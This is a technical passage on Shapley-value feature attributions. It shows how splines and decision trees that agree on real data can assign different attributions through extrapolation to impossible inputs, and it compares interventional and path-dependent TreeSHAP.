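The formulas behind these numbers are more informative. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, derive the components of a linear model with a product term. Their example has normally distributed features, but for marginal averaging the derivation uses only the means and the covariance, so it carries over to a binary X2. With means of 0 and ½ and a covariance of γ, it gives

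f2 = −β12γ

f12 = β12x1(x2 − ½) + β12γ.

The main effect of X2 is the same for X2 = 0 and X2 = 1, so all the variation in X2's attribution comes from its half of the interaction. The factor of ¼ is ½ for the equal split of the interaction times ½ for the distance between X2 and its mean. That distance equals the share of background rows with the other value of X2, so this is the earlier rule in a different form.

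A single attribution can also combine parts that offset each other. The 0.60 for X2 is the sum of −0.80 and +1.40, and at x1 = −0.80 the two parts cancel exactly. Hiabu and colleagues give a case where this is misleading, using the model x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For an explicand with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the first feature has a main effect of 0.4 and gets −0.4 from the interaction, so its marginal Shapley value is zero even though the model uses it. As Bordt and von Luxburg point out, we can't tell from a Shapley value alone whether it came from a main effect or from a mixture of interactions.

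In every real row, the product X1X2 equals max(X1, 0), which is a function of X1 alone. Real rows therefore contain no evidence that X2 changes the effect of X1, however many are collected. The interaction between X1 and X2 is 2.80 because the formula also covers inputs that never occur, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the features work together in the data.

### When the columns of the spline are the features

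In practice, a spline usually enters a regression as several basis columns computed from one original variable. The spline in the running example needs two columns, and more than one pair works. They can be X1 and max(X1, 0), or X1 and max(−X1, 0), because X1 + 2max(X1, 0) and 3X1 + 2max(−X1, 0) are the same function, with a slope of 1 below zero and 3 above.

If we give each column its own attribution, the calculation is short. The model is now a weighted sum of its columns, so each column gets its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. X1 has a mean of 0, and each of the two max columns has a mean of γ. At X1 = −2 this gives:

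| Columns | Model | First column | Second column | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and max(X1, 0) | X1 + 2max(X1, 0) | −2.00 | −0.80 | −2.80 |
| X1 and max(−X1, 0) | 3X1 + 2max(−X1, 0) | −6.00 | +3.20 | −2.80 |
| max(X1, 0) and max(−X1, 0) | 3max(X1, 0) − max(−X1, 0) | −1.20 | −1.60 | −2.80 |

(The first pair equals the conditional attributions of X1 and X2 given above. That is a coincidence, which happens only when β12 is twice β1.)

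Marginal averaging produces impossible inputs here too. For example, it may hold the X1 column at −2 while drawing 1.3 for max(X1, 0), even though max(−2, 0) is 0. These inputs don't distort the attributions because the model is additive in its columns, so each row of the table correctly describes its own formula.

The attributions of the X1 column still range from −2.00 to −6.00 for the same curve. The −6.00 is the height of the right-hand line continued to X1 = −2. Marginal averaging produced the same number from the impossible input (−2, 1), but here it comes from our choice of columns, which describe the left side as a correction to the right. The correction column's attribution, +3.20, is the correction of 4 minus its mean of 0.80.

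The rows of the table don't contradict each other, because they belong to different games with different players. A column such as max(−X1, 0) is a player only because someone chose it when setting up the regression. Few people want to know its share, and they usually want to know what the original variable contributed. They can find this by adding up the columns' Shapley values, which in each game sum to −2.80, the prediction minus the mean prediction.

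Some software does this automatically. R Documentation's *Additive SHAP* describes a function that returns one attribution per original variable. In its example, a regression on the iris data includes both a polynomial and a logarithm of sepal width, and the function combines them into a single attribution. It doesn't support models with interactions, or terms that mix several variables, such as log(x1/x2), so it should accept the spline X1 + 2max(X1, 0) but would not support the version with X1X2.

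Categorical variables raise the same issue, because many models represent them with a separate 0/1 column for each category. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes how an explanation of a non-smoker's low cancer risk can count not smoking twice, once because "smoker = no" is 1 and once because "smoker = yes" is 0. To measure the influence of race on a prediction, the paper adds up the attributions of all the race columns.

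Summing the Shapley values of a variable's columns doesn't always give the same result as treating the variable as a single player. If two columns of one variable have a three-way interaction with another feature, each of the three gets a third of the interaction, so the variable gets two thirds in total, whereas it would get half as a single player.

The attribution of a variable with only one column can also depend on how the variable is represented. Hwang and colleagues took a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, divided age into 12 equal-width intervals, and replaced each age with the median age in its interval. The classifier stayed the same, but for one person the attribution of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth in importance.

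X2 is computed from X1, so we could also add the two original attributions, which gives −3.40 + 0.60 = −2.80. This removes the impossible comparisons, because the two values now always change together. It works well if X2 is only there to bend the line. But if X2 is something like having a driving licence, which depends on age but also matters in its own right, the sum doesn't show the licence's separate share, which is what people wanted to know.

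## A decision tree that extrapolates with constants

At the impossible input (−2, 1), the spline's output was −6 because its right-hand line continued past the knot. A decision tree can fit the same data just as closely, but its output there is 0 or −2, depending on which feature it splits on first. That is enough to change the sign of X2's attribution.

### A leaf for every input

A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of splits, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. Every input ends up in a leaf, and a regression tree normally returns the mean outcome of the training rows in that leaf. *Decision Trees*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, describes the predictions as piecewise constant and therefore "not good at extrapolation".

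A tree still has an output everywhere, because each split divides a region in two and leaves nothing out. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) describes the leaves as boxes that fill the whole input space and can have infinite bounds. If the lowest split on X1 is at −2.5, the leaf below it extends from −2.5 to minus infinity.

The training rows in a leaf usually occupy only part of its box. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) calls a test point exterior if it falls in the leaf but outside the range of the leaf's training rows. An ordinary tree extrapolates with a constant, giving an exterior point the same output as the rest of the leaf, however far it is from those rows. In the running example, every impossible input is an exterior point of a leaf whose training rows all lie on one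 of the two real half-lines.

### Splitting on X2 first

Rozenfeld's second version of the example uses a tree that splits first on X2 and after that only on X1. We assume for now that the data have no noise and that the leaves are narrow enough for the tree to reproduce the spline exactly on real rows.

In the branch with X2 = 0, all the training rows have X1 at or below zero. The leaf nearest zero has no upper bound, so it also covers every positive X1, and its value is β0. The branch with X2 = 1 is the mirror image. The tree therefore computes

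f(x1, 0) = β0 + β1 min(x1, 0)

f(x1, 1) = β0 + (β1 + β12) max(x1, 0).

Each real line runs up to the knot and continues flat on the other side.

The mean prediction and the prediction for the explicand depend only on real rows, so v(∅) is still 0.80 and v({1,2}) is still −2. The other two coalitions use the flat parts. If we hold X1 at −2, half the background rows supply X2 = 0, where the output is −2, and half supply X2 = 1, where it is 0. Hence v({1}) = −1. If we hold X2 at 0, the output is X1 for the negative half of the rows and 0 for the positive half. The mean of min(X1, 0) is −γ, so v({2}) = −0.40. The attributions are

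φ1 = ½[−2 − (−0.40)] + ½[−1 − 0.80] = −1.70

φ2 = ½[−2 − (−1)] + ½[−0.40 − 0.80] = −1.10.

They sum to −2.80, as before. For the spline, X2 had an attribution of +0.60.

With symbols, v({1}) is β0 + ½β1x1 on the left and β0 + ½(β1 + β12)x1 on the right, while v({2}) is β0 − β1γ on the left and β0 + (β1 + β12)γ on the right. Substituting them gives Rozenfeld's attributions:

| | x1 ≤ 0, X2 = 0 | x1 > 0, X2 = 1 |
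|---|---|---|
| φ1 | ¾β1x1 + ½(β1 − β12)γ | ¾(β1 + β12)x1 − (½β1 + β12)γ |
| φ2 | ¼β1x1 − ½(β1 + β12)γ | ¼(β1 + β12)x1 + ½β1γ |

For the same four explicands that we used for the spline, these are:

| Explicand | Prediction | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | −2 | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.57 | −0.72 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | +0.13 | +0.57 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | +3.50 | +1.70 |

Rozenfeld notes that β12x1 no longer appears on the left side, but sees much the same problem in how the new formulas divide β1x1 between the features.

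The quarter has the same source as before. The term ¼[f(−2, 0) − f(−2, 1)] in φ2 was +1.00 for the spline and is ¼[−2 − 0] = −0.50 for the tree. The rest of φ2 changes from −0.40 to −0.60, because setting X2 to 0 in a positive background row now lowers the output to 0. The slope of X1's attribution is again three quarters of the slope on its own side plus a quarter of the extrapolated slope, which is now zero. A plot of φ1 against X1 would therefore have slopes of 0.75 and 2.25, although the prediction has slopes of 1 and 3.

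The tree's attributions look more sensible than the spline's in one respect. X2 now gets a negative attribution when it is 0 and a positive one when it is 1, which matches the lower predictions on the left. However, the attributions jump at the knot. Just to the left of zero they are −0.20 and −0.60, and just to the right they are −1.00 and +0.20, although the prediction is practically 0 in both places. The conditional attribution of X2 also jumps, from −0.80 to +0.80, so the jump alone doesn't prove that the extrapolation is bad. But the data provide no more evidence for an output of 0 at (−2, 1) than for an output of −6.

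### Other trees for the same data

Splits on X2 further down the tree would shrink φ2, as Rozenfeld also points out. We can calculate by how much and compare the result with that for a tree that never uses X2.

Suppose the tree first cuts X1 at −1. All the training rows below the cut have X2 = 0, so X2 is useless there and the tree continues with X1 alone. Above the cut it splits on X2 and then on X1. The input (−2, 1) now lands in the same leaf as the explicand, so its output is −2 and v({1}) = −2. Positive rows with X2 set to 0 still get an output of 0, so v({2}) stays at −0.40. This gives

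φ1 = ½[−2 − (−0.40)] + ½[−2 − 0.80] = −2.20

φ2 = ½[−2 − (−2)] + ½[−0.40 − 0.80] = −0.60.

If the tree never uses X2, holding X2 changes nothing. Then v({1}) = −2 and v({2}) = 0.80, so

φ1 = ½[−2 − 0.80] + ½[−2 − 0.80] = −2.80

φ2 = ½[−2 − (−2)] + ½[0.80 − 0.80] = 0.

A first cut above zero has a different effect. Suppose the tree cuts X1 at 0.5 and then splits the lower branch on X2. Setting X2 to 0 no longer affects rows with X1 above 0.5, since their branch doesn't use X2. They contribute 3 times the normal density at 0.5, or 1.06, to v({2}), which becomes −0.40 + 1.06 = 0.66. The input (−2, 1) is in the lower branch and has an output of 0, so v({1}) = −1. Therefore

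φ1 = ½[−2 − 0.66] + ½[−1 − 0.80] = −2.23

φ2 = ½[−2 − (−1)] + ½[0.66 − 0.80] = −0.57.

If the tree also splits on X1 at −0.3 before it uses X2, the explicand falls outside the band where the prediction depends on X2. Then v({1}) = −2, and φ2 shrinks to ½[0.66 − 0.80] = −0.07.

| Order of splits | Output at (−2, 1) | v({1}) | v({2}) | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2, then X1 | 0 | −1 | −0.40 | −1.70 | −1.10 |
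| X1 at −1, then X2, then X1 | −2 | −2 | −0.40 | −2.20 | −0.60 |
| X1 at 0.5, then X2, then X1 | 0 | −1 | 0.66 | −2.23 | −0.57 |
| X1 at 0.5 and −0.3, then X2, then X1 | −2 | −2 | 0.66 | −2.73 | −0.07 |
| X1 only | −2 | −2 | 0.80 | −2.80 | 0 |

All five trees make the same prediction for every row that can occur, and the table covers the full range of possible φ2 values. The leaf that contains (−2, 1) must contain some training rows. If the tree does not split on X2 on the way to that leaf, the explicand is in the same leaf and the output is −2. If it does, the leaf's training rows all have positive X1, so the leaf must extend across X1 = 0, and in a finely split tree its value is then practically 0. By the same reasoning, when we set X2 to 0 in the positive rows, their output either stays the same or drops to 0. Finely split trees can therefore only give X2 an attribution between −1.10 and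 0, so none can match the spline's +0.60.

The order of splits matters here only because it changes the tree's outputs in the empty region. McTavish, Boner and colleagues illustrate this in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) with two trees for the rule "X1 AND X2". One splits on X1 first and the other on X2 first, but they agree on all four possible inputs. Their SHAP values are therefore the same, because SHAP values depend only on the function that the tree computes. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues make the same point about marginal Shapley values in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023).

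Some other measures do change. Gini importance, for example, adds up how much each feature's splits improve the separation of the training rows, and it gives different answers for the two AND trees. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) describes this as a flaw in such measures. The trees in our table, by contrast, are different functions, although they differ only where there are no data.

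### Why training doesn't settle the order

Tree software usually builds a tree greedily. At each node it tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that most reduces squared error on the training rows. A split's score depends only on how it divides those rows.

A split on X2 sends the same rows left and right as a split on X1 at zero, so the two always have the same score, however noisy the outcomes are. If the algorithm chooses X1, then X2 is constant in both new branches and the tree can't split on it there. If it chooses X2, the branches extend across the empty region as described above.

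Software breaks such ties by rules unrelated to the data. According to scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeRegressor* page, the algorithm shuffles the features at every split and picks at random among equally good splits, so the tree can vary from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed. According to an answer on the forum of a scikit-learn course, *Collinearity and Gradient Boosted Machines*, the library's histogram-based boosting instead always picks the first feature it explores. With this rule, swapping two columns could move an attribution from one feature to the other.

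The tie matters only when a split at zero is the best available, and in the running example it isn't the best first split. A cut at zero on either feature removes about 58% of the variance in the outcome, while a cut on X1 at about 0.5 removes about 70%, because most of the variation is on the steep right side. So with plenty of data, an ordinary greedy algorithm would not grow Rozenfeld's tree but would start like the third and fourth trees in the table. In the branch below 0.5, a cut on X1 near −0.3 beats a split on X2 by only about 2%, so chance can easily decide between them in a dataset of modest size. For our explicand, that choice changes φ2 from −0.57 to −0.07 or closer to zero.

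X2 often does come first when the software considers only some of the features at each split. Random forests, which average many trees, commonly do this to make the trees differ. XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, has settings that restrict each tree, level or node to a random fraction of the columns, although by default it uses all of them. Suppose a forest considers one randomly chosen feature per split. Half of its trees start with X2 and have a φ2 of −1.10. A quarter start with X1 and use X2 next, which gives −0.57, and the rest have a φ2 of almost 0. Averaging models also averages their marginal Shapley values, so the forest's φ2 is about −0.70. A forest that considers both features at every split would have a φ2 between −0.07 and 0. With enough noise-free data, the two forests would make the same predictions on all real rows.

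A tree model's attributions are not as robust to correlated features as its predictions are. XGBoost's guide *Understand your dataset with XGBoost* adds several transformations of age to a dataset and says there is nothing to fix, because tree algorithms are "very robust" to such correlated features. That is reasonable advice for people who only want good predictions.

Real datasets also tend to allow many near-optimal trees. McTavish and colleagues used records of 6,907 people released from prison to predict rearrest within two years, and counted the small trees whose training score was close to the best possible. They found about 12,800 trees on average, or about 2,100 after merging those that compute the same function. Unlike our trees, these may disagree on some real rows, but their training scores give little reason to prefer any one of them.

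### Coarser leaves and noisy outcomes

The formulas above assume infinitely narrow leaves, so their smooth slopes are the limit of very small steps. A real tree's predictions are piecewise constant, and Filom and colleagues prove that its marginal Shapley values are too, staying constant within each cell of a grid that the tree's cuts define.

Wider steps also change what the tree extrapolates. The leaf nearest the knot no longer has a value of 0, because it averages over rows some distance away. The next table keeps the tree that splits on X2 first but divides each side of zero into equally filled leaves:

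| Leaves per side | Prediction at (−2, 0) | Output at (−2, 1) | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | −2.00 | 0 | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| 10 | −2.06 | 0.19 | −1.68 | −1.18 |
| 2 | −1.27 | 0.97 | −0.83 | −1.24 |

With ten leaves per side, the ideal calculation is still a good guide. With two, the tree loses much of the detail in X1, and X2 becomes the more important feature. But this table mixes two effects, because the coarser trees also make different predictions on real rows.

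Noise has the largest effect when leaves are small. By default, scikit-learn keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, which with noisy outcomes typically means one training row per leaf. In the branch with X2 = 1, the row with the smallest positive X1 then determines the output for every negative X1. If noise makes that row's outcome 1 too high, the output at (−2, 1) rises from 0 to 1, and φ2 falls from −1.10 to −1.35. Among real inputs, the same error affects only a narrow interval next to zero, so it would barely change the test error. The scikit-learn guide suggests trying a minimum of five rows per leaf. Averaging five rows would more than halve the typical size of this error but would make the fit near the knot slightly less accurate.

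Noise also moves the cuts. *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees* (2007) reports that the estimated position of a split converges at a cube-root rate, so halving the typical error takes eight times as much data. With convergence this slow, two samples from the same population can easily produce trees with different early cuts, and the early cuts determine which leaf covers an empty region.

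*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows that a tree can go wrong in this way even when the outcome has no noise. The simulation used 200 rows with two nearly equal features and an outcome of x1 + x2². Cross-validation selected a tree with about 100 leaves. Apley plotted the tree's average output with x1 held fixed and x2 drawn from all the rows, which is the marginal v({1}). For x1 near 0.2, this average was much too high because the tree greatly overestimated the outcome in the corner with no data, where x1 is small and x2 is large.

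The tree has no leaf whose value was learned in that corner, so its errors there can be large. At (0.2, 0.9) the true value is 1.01, but a leaf that extends there from the data near (0.9, 0.9) predicts about 1.71, and one that extends from the data near (0.2, 0.2) predicts about 0.24. With two continuous features, many more leaves can reach an empty corner than in the running example. Hooker and Mentch showed that almost any training row could share a leaf with a point in such a corner, depending on where the tree splits.

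A tree extrapolates with constants when its leaves are constant, but it can have other kinds of leaves. A tree that splits once on X2 and fits a straight line in each of its two leaves computes the same function as the spline, including the −6 at (−2, 1), so X2 gets +0.60 again. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes leaves that return their mean near the training rows and gradually switch to a more flexible statistical model further away, with uncertainty that grows with the distance. Such a tree can report high uncertainty at (−2, 1), but marginal averaging would use only its prediction there.

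## What the two versions of TreeSHAP compute

Most people who explain tree models use TreeSHAP, a family of algorithms that compute Shapley values quickly by using the tree's structure. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the paper behind the SHAP library's TreeExplainer, presents an exact method for computing Shapley values, but TreeSHAP has two versions with different value functions. For the tree that splits on X2 first, the interventional version gives X2 its marginal Shapley value, −1.10, while the path-dependent version gives −1.30.

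### One explicand and one background row

The interventional version uses the fact that a marginal Shapley value is an average of comparisons with single background rows. Each comparison mixes the features of the explicand and the background row in every possible way, which gives about a million inputs if there are 20 features. A tree has far fewer leaves, so many of these inputs reach the same leaf, and the algorithm can go through the leaves instead of the coalitions.

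It starts at the root and checks at each split which way the explicand and the background row would go:

- If both go the same way, the algorithm follows them and records nothing.
- If they part and the path hasn't yet recorded this feature, it follows both branches. On the explicand's side it notes that the feature comes from the explicand, and on the other side that it comes from the background row.
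- If they part and the path already has a note for this feature, it follows only the row named in the note.

Each leaf that the algorithm reaches has a list of a features that must come from the explicand and b features that must come from the background row. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, gave the first detailed proof that these lists are all we need. Among the listed features, exactly one coalition leads to the leaf. The leaf's value therefore counts only when a feature completes that coalition or breaks it. Each of the a features gets

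(a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! × the leaf's value,

each of the b features gets

−a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! × the leaf's value,

and all other features get nothing from this leaf.

The coarsest tree in the previous section is small enough to do this by hand. It splits on X2 and then cuts X1 at −0.67 in one branch and at 0.67 in the other, which gives four equally filled leaves. Let the explicand be (−2, 0) as usual and the background row (1, 1). The two rows part at every split, so the algorithm reaches all four leaves:

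| Leaf | Value | Input that ends there | Added to φ1 | Added to φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 = 0, X1 below −0.67 | −1.27 | (−2, 0), the explicand | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| X2 = 0, X1 above −0.67 | −0.32 | (1, 0), impossible | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| X2 = 1, X1 below 0.67 | 0.97 | (−2, 1), impossible | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| X2 = 1, X1 above 0.67 | 3.81 | (1, 1), the background row | −1.91 | −1.91 |
| Sum of unrounded values | | | −1.89 | −3.19 |

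The algorithm never constructs the input (−2, 1), but it uses the value of the leaf that input would reach. Together, the two impossible inputs raise φ1 by 0.65 and lower φ2 by the same amount.

They cancel in the total because, for any leaf with features on both lists, the a positive shares add up to a! b!/(a + b)! times the leaf's value, and the b negative shares add up to minus that amount. A mixed input can therefore move credit from one feature to another but can't change the sum. By default, SHAP checks that the attributions add up to the model's output, but this check wouldn't detect bad extrapolation even if the leaf for (−2, 1) had a value of a million.

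### All the rows and all the trees

To get the marginal Shapley values, the algorithm repeats the comparison for every background row and averages the results. In the four-leaf tree, a quarter of the rows fall into each leaf, and all the rows in a leaf give the same result:

| Background rows | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 below −0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 from −0.67 to 0 | −0.95 | 0 |
| X1 from 0 to 0.67 | −0.47 | −1.77 |
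| X1 above 0.67 | −1.89 | −3.19 |
| Average | −0.83 | −1.24 |

These averages match the attributions we calculated for this tree from the four values of v. If the model is a sum of many trees, additivity allows the algorithm to explain each tree separately and add the attributions. The result is exact for the chosen background rows and includes the contributions of impossible inputs.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, show how to pass partial sums up the tree so that one comparison takes time proportional to the number of nodes. The total time per explicand is then proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of nodes per tree and the number of background rows. For 1,000 trees with 63 nodes each and 1,000 background rows, this is about 63 million steps.

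To limit this computation, people usually use only a sample of the training data as background. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. For the finely split tree that starts with X2, the attribution of −1.10 would have a standard error of 0.13 with 100 rows and 0.04 with 1,000. A larger sample brings the result closer to −1.10, but that number still depends on the tree's output of 0 at (−2, 1).

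Sampling is unnecessary for the trees built by CatBoost, a boosting library that uses the same feature and threshold for every split on a level, so that the leaves form a regular grid. In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom and colleagues show that the number of training points in each leaf is enough to compute marginal Shapley values with the whole training set as background. Their algorithm computes a table of attributions for each tree in advance and then looks them up. This avoids the sampling error of a small background but still uses the same off-support outputs.

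### Following both branches

The path-dependent version needs no background data because it uses the training-row counts stored at the tree's nodes. To calculate v(S), it goes down the tree from the root. At a split on a held feature, it follows the explicand. At a split on a left-out feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of the node's training rows that went that way. v(S) is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

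In the finely split tree that starts with X2, if we fix only X1 = −2, the algorithm follows both branches at the root, each with a weight of ½. The X2 = 0 branch gives an output of −2. The X2 = 1 branch leads to the leaf nearest zero, where the output is 0. So v({1}) = −1, the same as under marginal averaging. All the training rows in that second leaf have positive X1, so this value still depends on the impossible input (−2, 1).

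If we hold only X2, the algorithm enters the X2 = 0 branch and follows every split on X1 both ways. The training rows in this branch all have negative X1. The weighted average is therefore the mean prediction for real rows with X2 = 0, which is −0.80. This is a true conditional mean, whereas marginal averaging gave −0.40. The attributions are

φ1 = ½[−2 − (−0.80)] + ½[−1 − 0.80] = −1.50

φ2 = ½[−2 − (−1)] + ½[−0.80 − 0.80] = −1.30.

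| | v({1}) | v({2}) | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −1 | −0.40 | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| Path-dependent | −1 | −0.80 | −1.50 | −1.30 |
| Conditional | −2 | −0.80 | −2.00 | −0.80 |

The path-dependent method uses the marginal v({1}) and the conditional v({2}), but its attribution for X2 doesn't lie between the marginal and conditional attributions. Replacing the conditional v({1}) with the marginal one lowers φ2 by 0.50, and doing the same for v({2}) raises it by 0.20, so the marginal φ2 is 0.30 below the conditional one. The path-dependent method makes only the first replacement, so its φ2 is 0.50 below the conditional one.

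The order of the splits determines which values of v are conditional. The training rows at a node have passed every split above it, so the branch weights at a split on a left-out feature reflect any held features used in splits above it, but not those used only below.

Researchers describe the purpose of this version differently. Chen, Lundberg and Lee treat it as an approximation to the marginal values that is biased because it conditions on parent nodes. Filom and colleagues say it was meant to estimate conditional values, and show that in general it estimates neither marginal nor conditional values, even with very large datasets. If the features are independent, it gives the marginal values, which then equal the conditional values.

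The other trees from the previous section show how much the order matters. All five trees make the same predictions on real rows, so the conditional attribution of X2 is −0.80 for each.

| Order of splits | Marginal φ2 | Path-dependent φ2 |
|---|---|---|
| X2, then X1 | −1.10 | −1.30 |
| X1 at −1, then X2, then X1 | −0.60 | −0.71 |
| X1 at 0.5, then X2, then X1 | −0.57 | −0.42 |
| X1 at 0.5 and −0.3, then X2, then X1 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
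| X1 only | 0 | 0 |

The path-dependent method works best for the tree that first cuts X1 at −1. For that tree, it uses no impossible combinations, and only its weights are wrong. When we hold X2 at 0, it gives the rows with X1 below −1 a weight of 16%, their share of all rows, although they make up 32% of the rows with X2 = 0. If the first cut is at 0.5, the method again uses the output at (−2, 1), and its result is further from −0.80 than the marginal one. Across the five trees, the path-dependent attributions vary even more than the marginal ones.

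Path-dependent TreeSHAP avoids extrapolation for some trees but not others. It is also a poor substitute for conditional Shapley values, even though it uses conditional means for some coalitions.

### Which version the software runs

In SHAP, the feature_perturbation setting selects the version. Its default was "interventional" before release 0.47 and has been "auto" since then. "Auto" means interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. For the tree that starts with X2, leaving out the background data would therefore change the attribution of X2 from −1.10 to −1.30, without any change to the model. Only the interventional version can explain predicted probabilities as well as the model's raw output.

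shapiq, a Python library for Shapley values and interactions, uses the path-dependent version by default. A study that reports only "TreeSHAP values" could therefore mean either version, and readers need to know the library, its release and whether the authors supplied background data.

Newer algorithms haven't changed this choice. shapiq uses Quadrature-TreeSHAP for path-dependent values and can use Woodelf for large interventional calculations, both described in 2026 papers. These algorithms compute the same two quantities in different ways, so the results in this section also apply to them.

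### Two trees for the same function

Implementation invariance means that two models with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Marginal Shapley values satisfy it, as the two trees for "X1 AND X2" illustrated, and so do conditional ones. Filom and colleagues show with a small example that path-dependent TreeSHAP violates it.

Their example has two features between −1 and 1. The data and the model's outputs are:

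| | X1 negative | X1 positive |
|---|---|---|
| X2 positive | 27% of rows, output 1 | 39% of rows, output 2 |
| X2 negative | 33% of rows, output 2.03 | 1% of rows, output 2.03 |

One tree splits on X2 at the root and then on X1 if X2 is positive. The other splits on X1 at the root and then on X2 on both sides. They compute the same function. For an explicand with negative X1 and positive X2, the prediction is 1 and the mean prediction is 1.74, so the attributions must add up to −0.74. With these numbers, we get:

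| | v({1}) | v({2}) | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, either tree | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Path-dependent, X2 at the root | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, X1 at the root | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.287 | −0.453 |

X1 contributes more to the low prediction when X2 is at the root, and X2 contributes more when X1 is. This is because holding the root feature gives a conditional mean (1.59 or 1.57 in the table), while holding the other feature gives the marginal value. The order of the splits therefore determines which kind of value each feature gets.

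This reversal affects every explicand in the same region, which contains 27% of the data. A training algorithm could easily produce either tree, because the variance that remains after the first split differs by only about 1% between them. Filom and colleagues point out that US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. A lender that ranked the factors by path-dependent attributions could give an applicant a different main reason depending on how the software arranged the tree.

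The path-dependent version can't calculate the marginal values because the counts stored in the tree don't contain enough information. In the tree with X2 at the root, a single leaf contains all the rows with negative X2, so the tree doesn't record how many of them have negative X1, yet the marginal v({2}) depends on the overall share of rows with negative X1, which is 60%. Both kinds of attribution are constant within each cell of the grid formed by a tree's cuts, but the marginal values depend on the probabilities of these cells, while the path-dependent values depend only on the probabilities of the leaves, which may combine several cells.

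### Two kinds of dependence on the model

In this example, the two trees agree on every possible input, and their path-dependent attributions differ only because the function is written in two ways. Extrapolation isn't the cause, since all four combinations of signs occur in the data.

The five trees in the running example, by contrast, compute different functions, although their outputs differ only on impossible inputs. Implementation invariance therefore does not require them to have the same attributions. Interventional TreeSHAP satisfies this requirement but can still depend on outputs that no data can test. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can depend on those outputs and also on how the tree is written.

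An older method has only the second kind of dependence. Ando Saabas proposed following the explicand down the tree and crediting each split's feature with the resulting change in the mean prediction. SHAP has offered this as a fast approximation to TreeSHAP, with a warning that it considers only one ordering of the features. In the tree that starts with X2, the mean falls from 0.80 to −0.80 at the root and then to −2, so X2 gets −1.60 and X1 gets −1.20. In the tree that uses only X1, X2 gets 0 and X1 gets −2.80. Extrapolation doesn't cause this difference, because all of these means come from real rows.

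## Models that agree on all the data and disagree in their attributions

In the running example, the spline gives X2 an attribution of +0.60, while finely split trees give it anything from −1.10 to 0. These numbers depend on how splines and trees extrapolate. By choosing a model's outputs for impossible inputs, we could give X2 any attribution without changing the predictions for real rows.

### Choosing the attribution first

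For the explicand (−2, 0), impossible inputs enter the calculation in two places. One is the output at (−2, 1), which we call a. The other is the group of background rows with positive X1, whose outputs change when we set X2 to 0. We add up these new outputs, divide by the number of all background rows, and call the result m. Then

v({1}) = ½(−2) + ½a

v({2}) = −0.40 + m

φ2 = −1.10 − ¼a + ½m.

For the spline, a is −6 and m is 0.40. For the tree that splits on X2 first, both are 0.

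The data don't restrict a or m. If we keep m at 0, we can pick an attribution for X2 and solve for a:

| Output at (−2, 1) | φ1 | φ2 |
|---|---|---|
| 395.6 | +97.20 | −100 |
| 0 | −1.70 | −1.10 |
| −4.4 | −2.80 | 0 |
| −404.4 | −102.80 | +100 |

All four models predict −2 for the explicand and agree on every other real row, so the attributions still sum to −2.80.

Someone would probably notice an attribution of 100 for a prediction of −2, but we can also choose less conspicuous attributions for all rows at once. The only condition is that the attributions of X2 average zero over the data. This is because v({1}) and v({2}) cancel when averaged over all explicands, since both averages equal the model's mean output when the two values come from different rows.

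For example, suppose the model returns −3x1 when X1 is negative and X2 = 1, and 6.38 − 9x1 when X1 is positive and X2 = 0. At the explicand, a is now 6 and m is −0.40, so

φ1 = ½[−2 − (−0.80)] + ½[2 − 0.80] = 0

φ2 = ½[−2 − 2] + ½[−0.80 − 0.80] = −2.80.

For every real row, X1 likewise gets zero and X2 gets the whole difference between the prediction and the mean, even though X2 has only two values and X1 alone determines every prediction. Ordinary training algorithms are unlikely to produce this model, but no one could distinguish it from the spline using test data.

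### When the data determine the attributions

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general result about when this can happen. They measure the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. This distance depends on whether we average over real rows, which follow P, or over the inputs that marginal averaging produces, which follow the mixture P̃ from the second section.

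If two models are close under P̃, the distribution of pasted inputs, their marginal attributions are close too. With two features, the root-mean-square difference in either attribution is at most twice the distance between the models under P̃. But we can only estimate the distance under P from a test set.

The theorem describes what we can conclude from P alone. If P̃ gives no probability to impossible inputs, as with the two correlated normal features above, then models that agree on all possible inputs have the same marginal attributions.

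If P̃ reaches impossible inputs, every model has a counterpart that makes the same predictions on the data but different ones on pasted inputs. Let h be the difference between the two models, which is zero on all real rows. Shapley values are additive, so the two models' attributions differ by those of h. The data therefore determine the marginal attributions only if every such h has attributions of zero.

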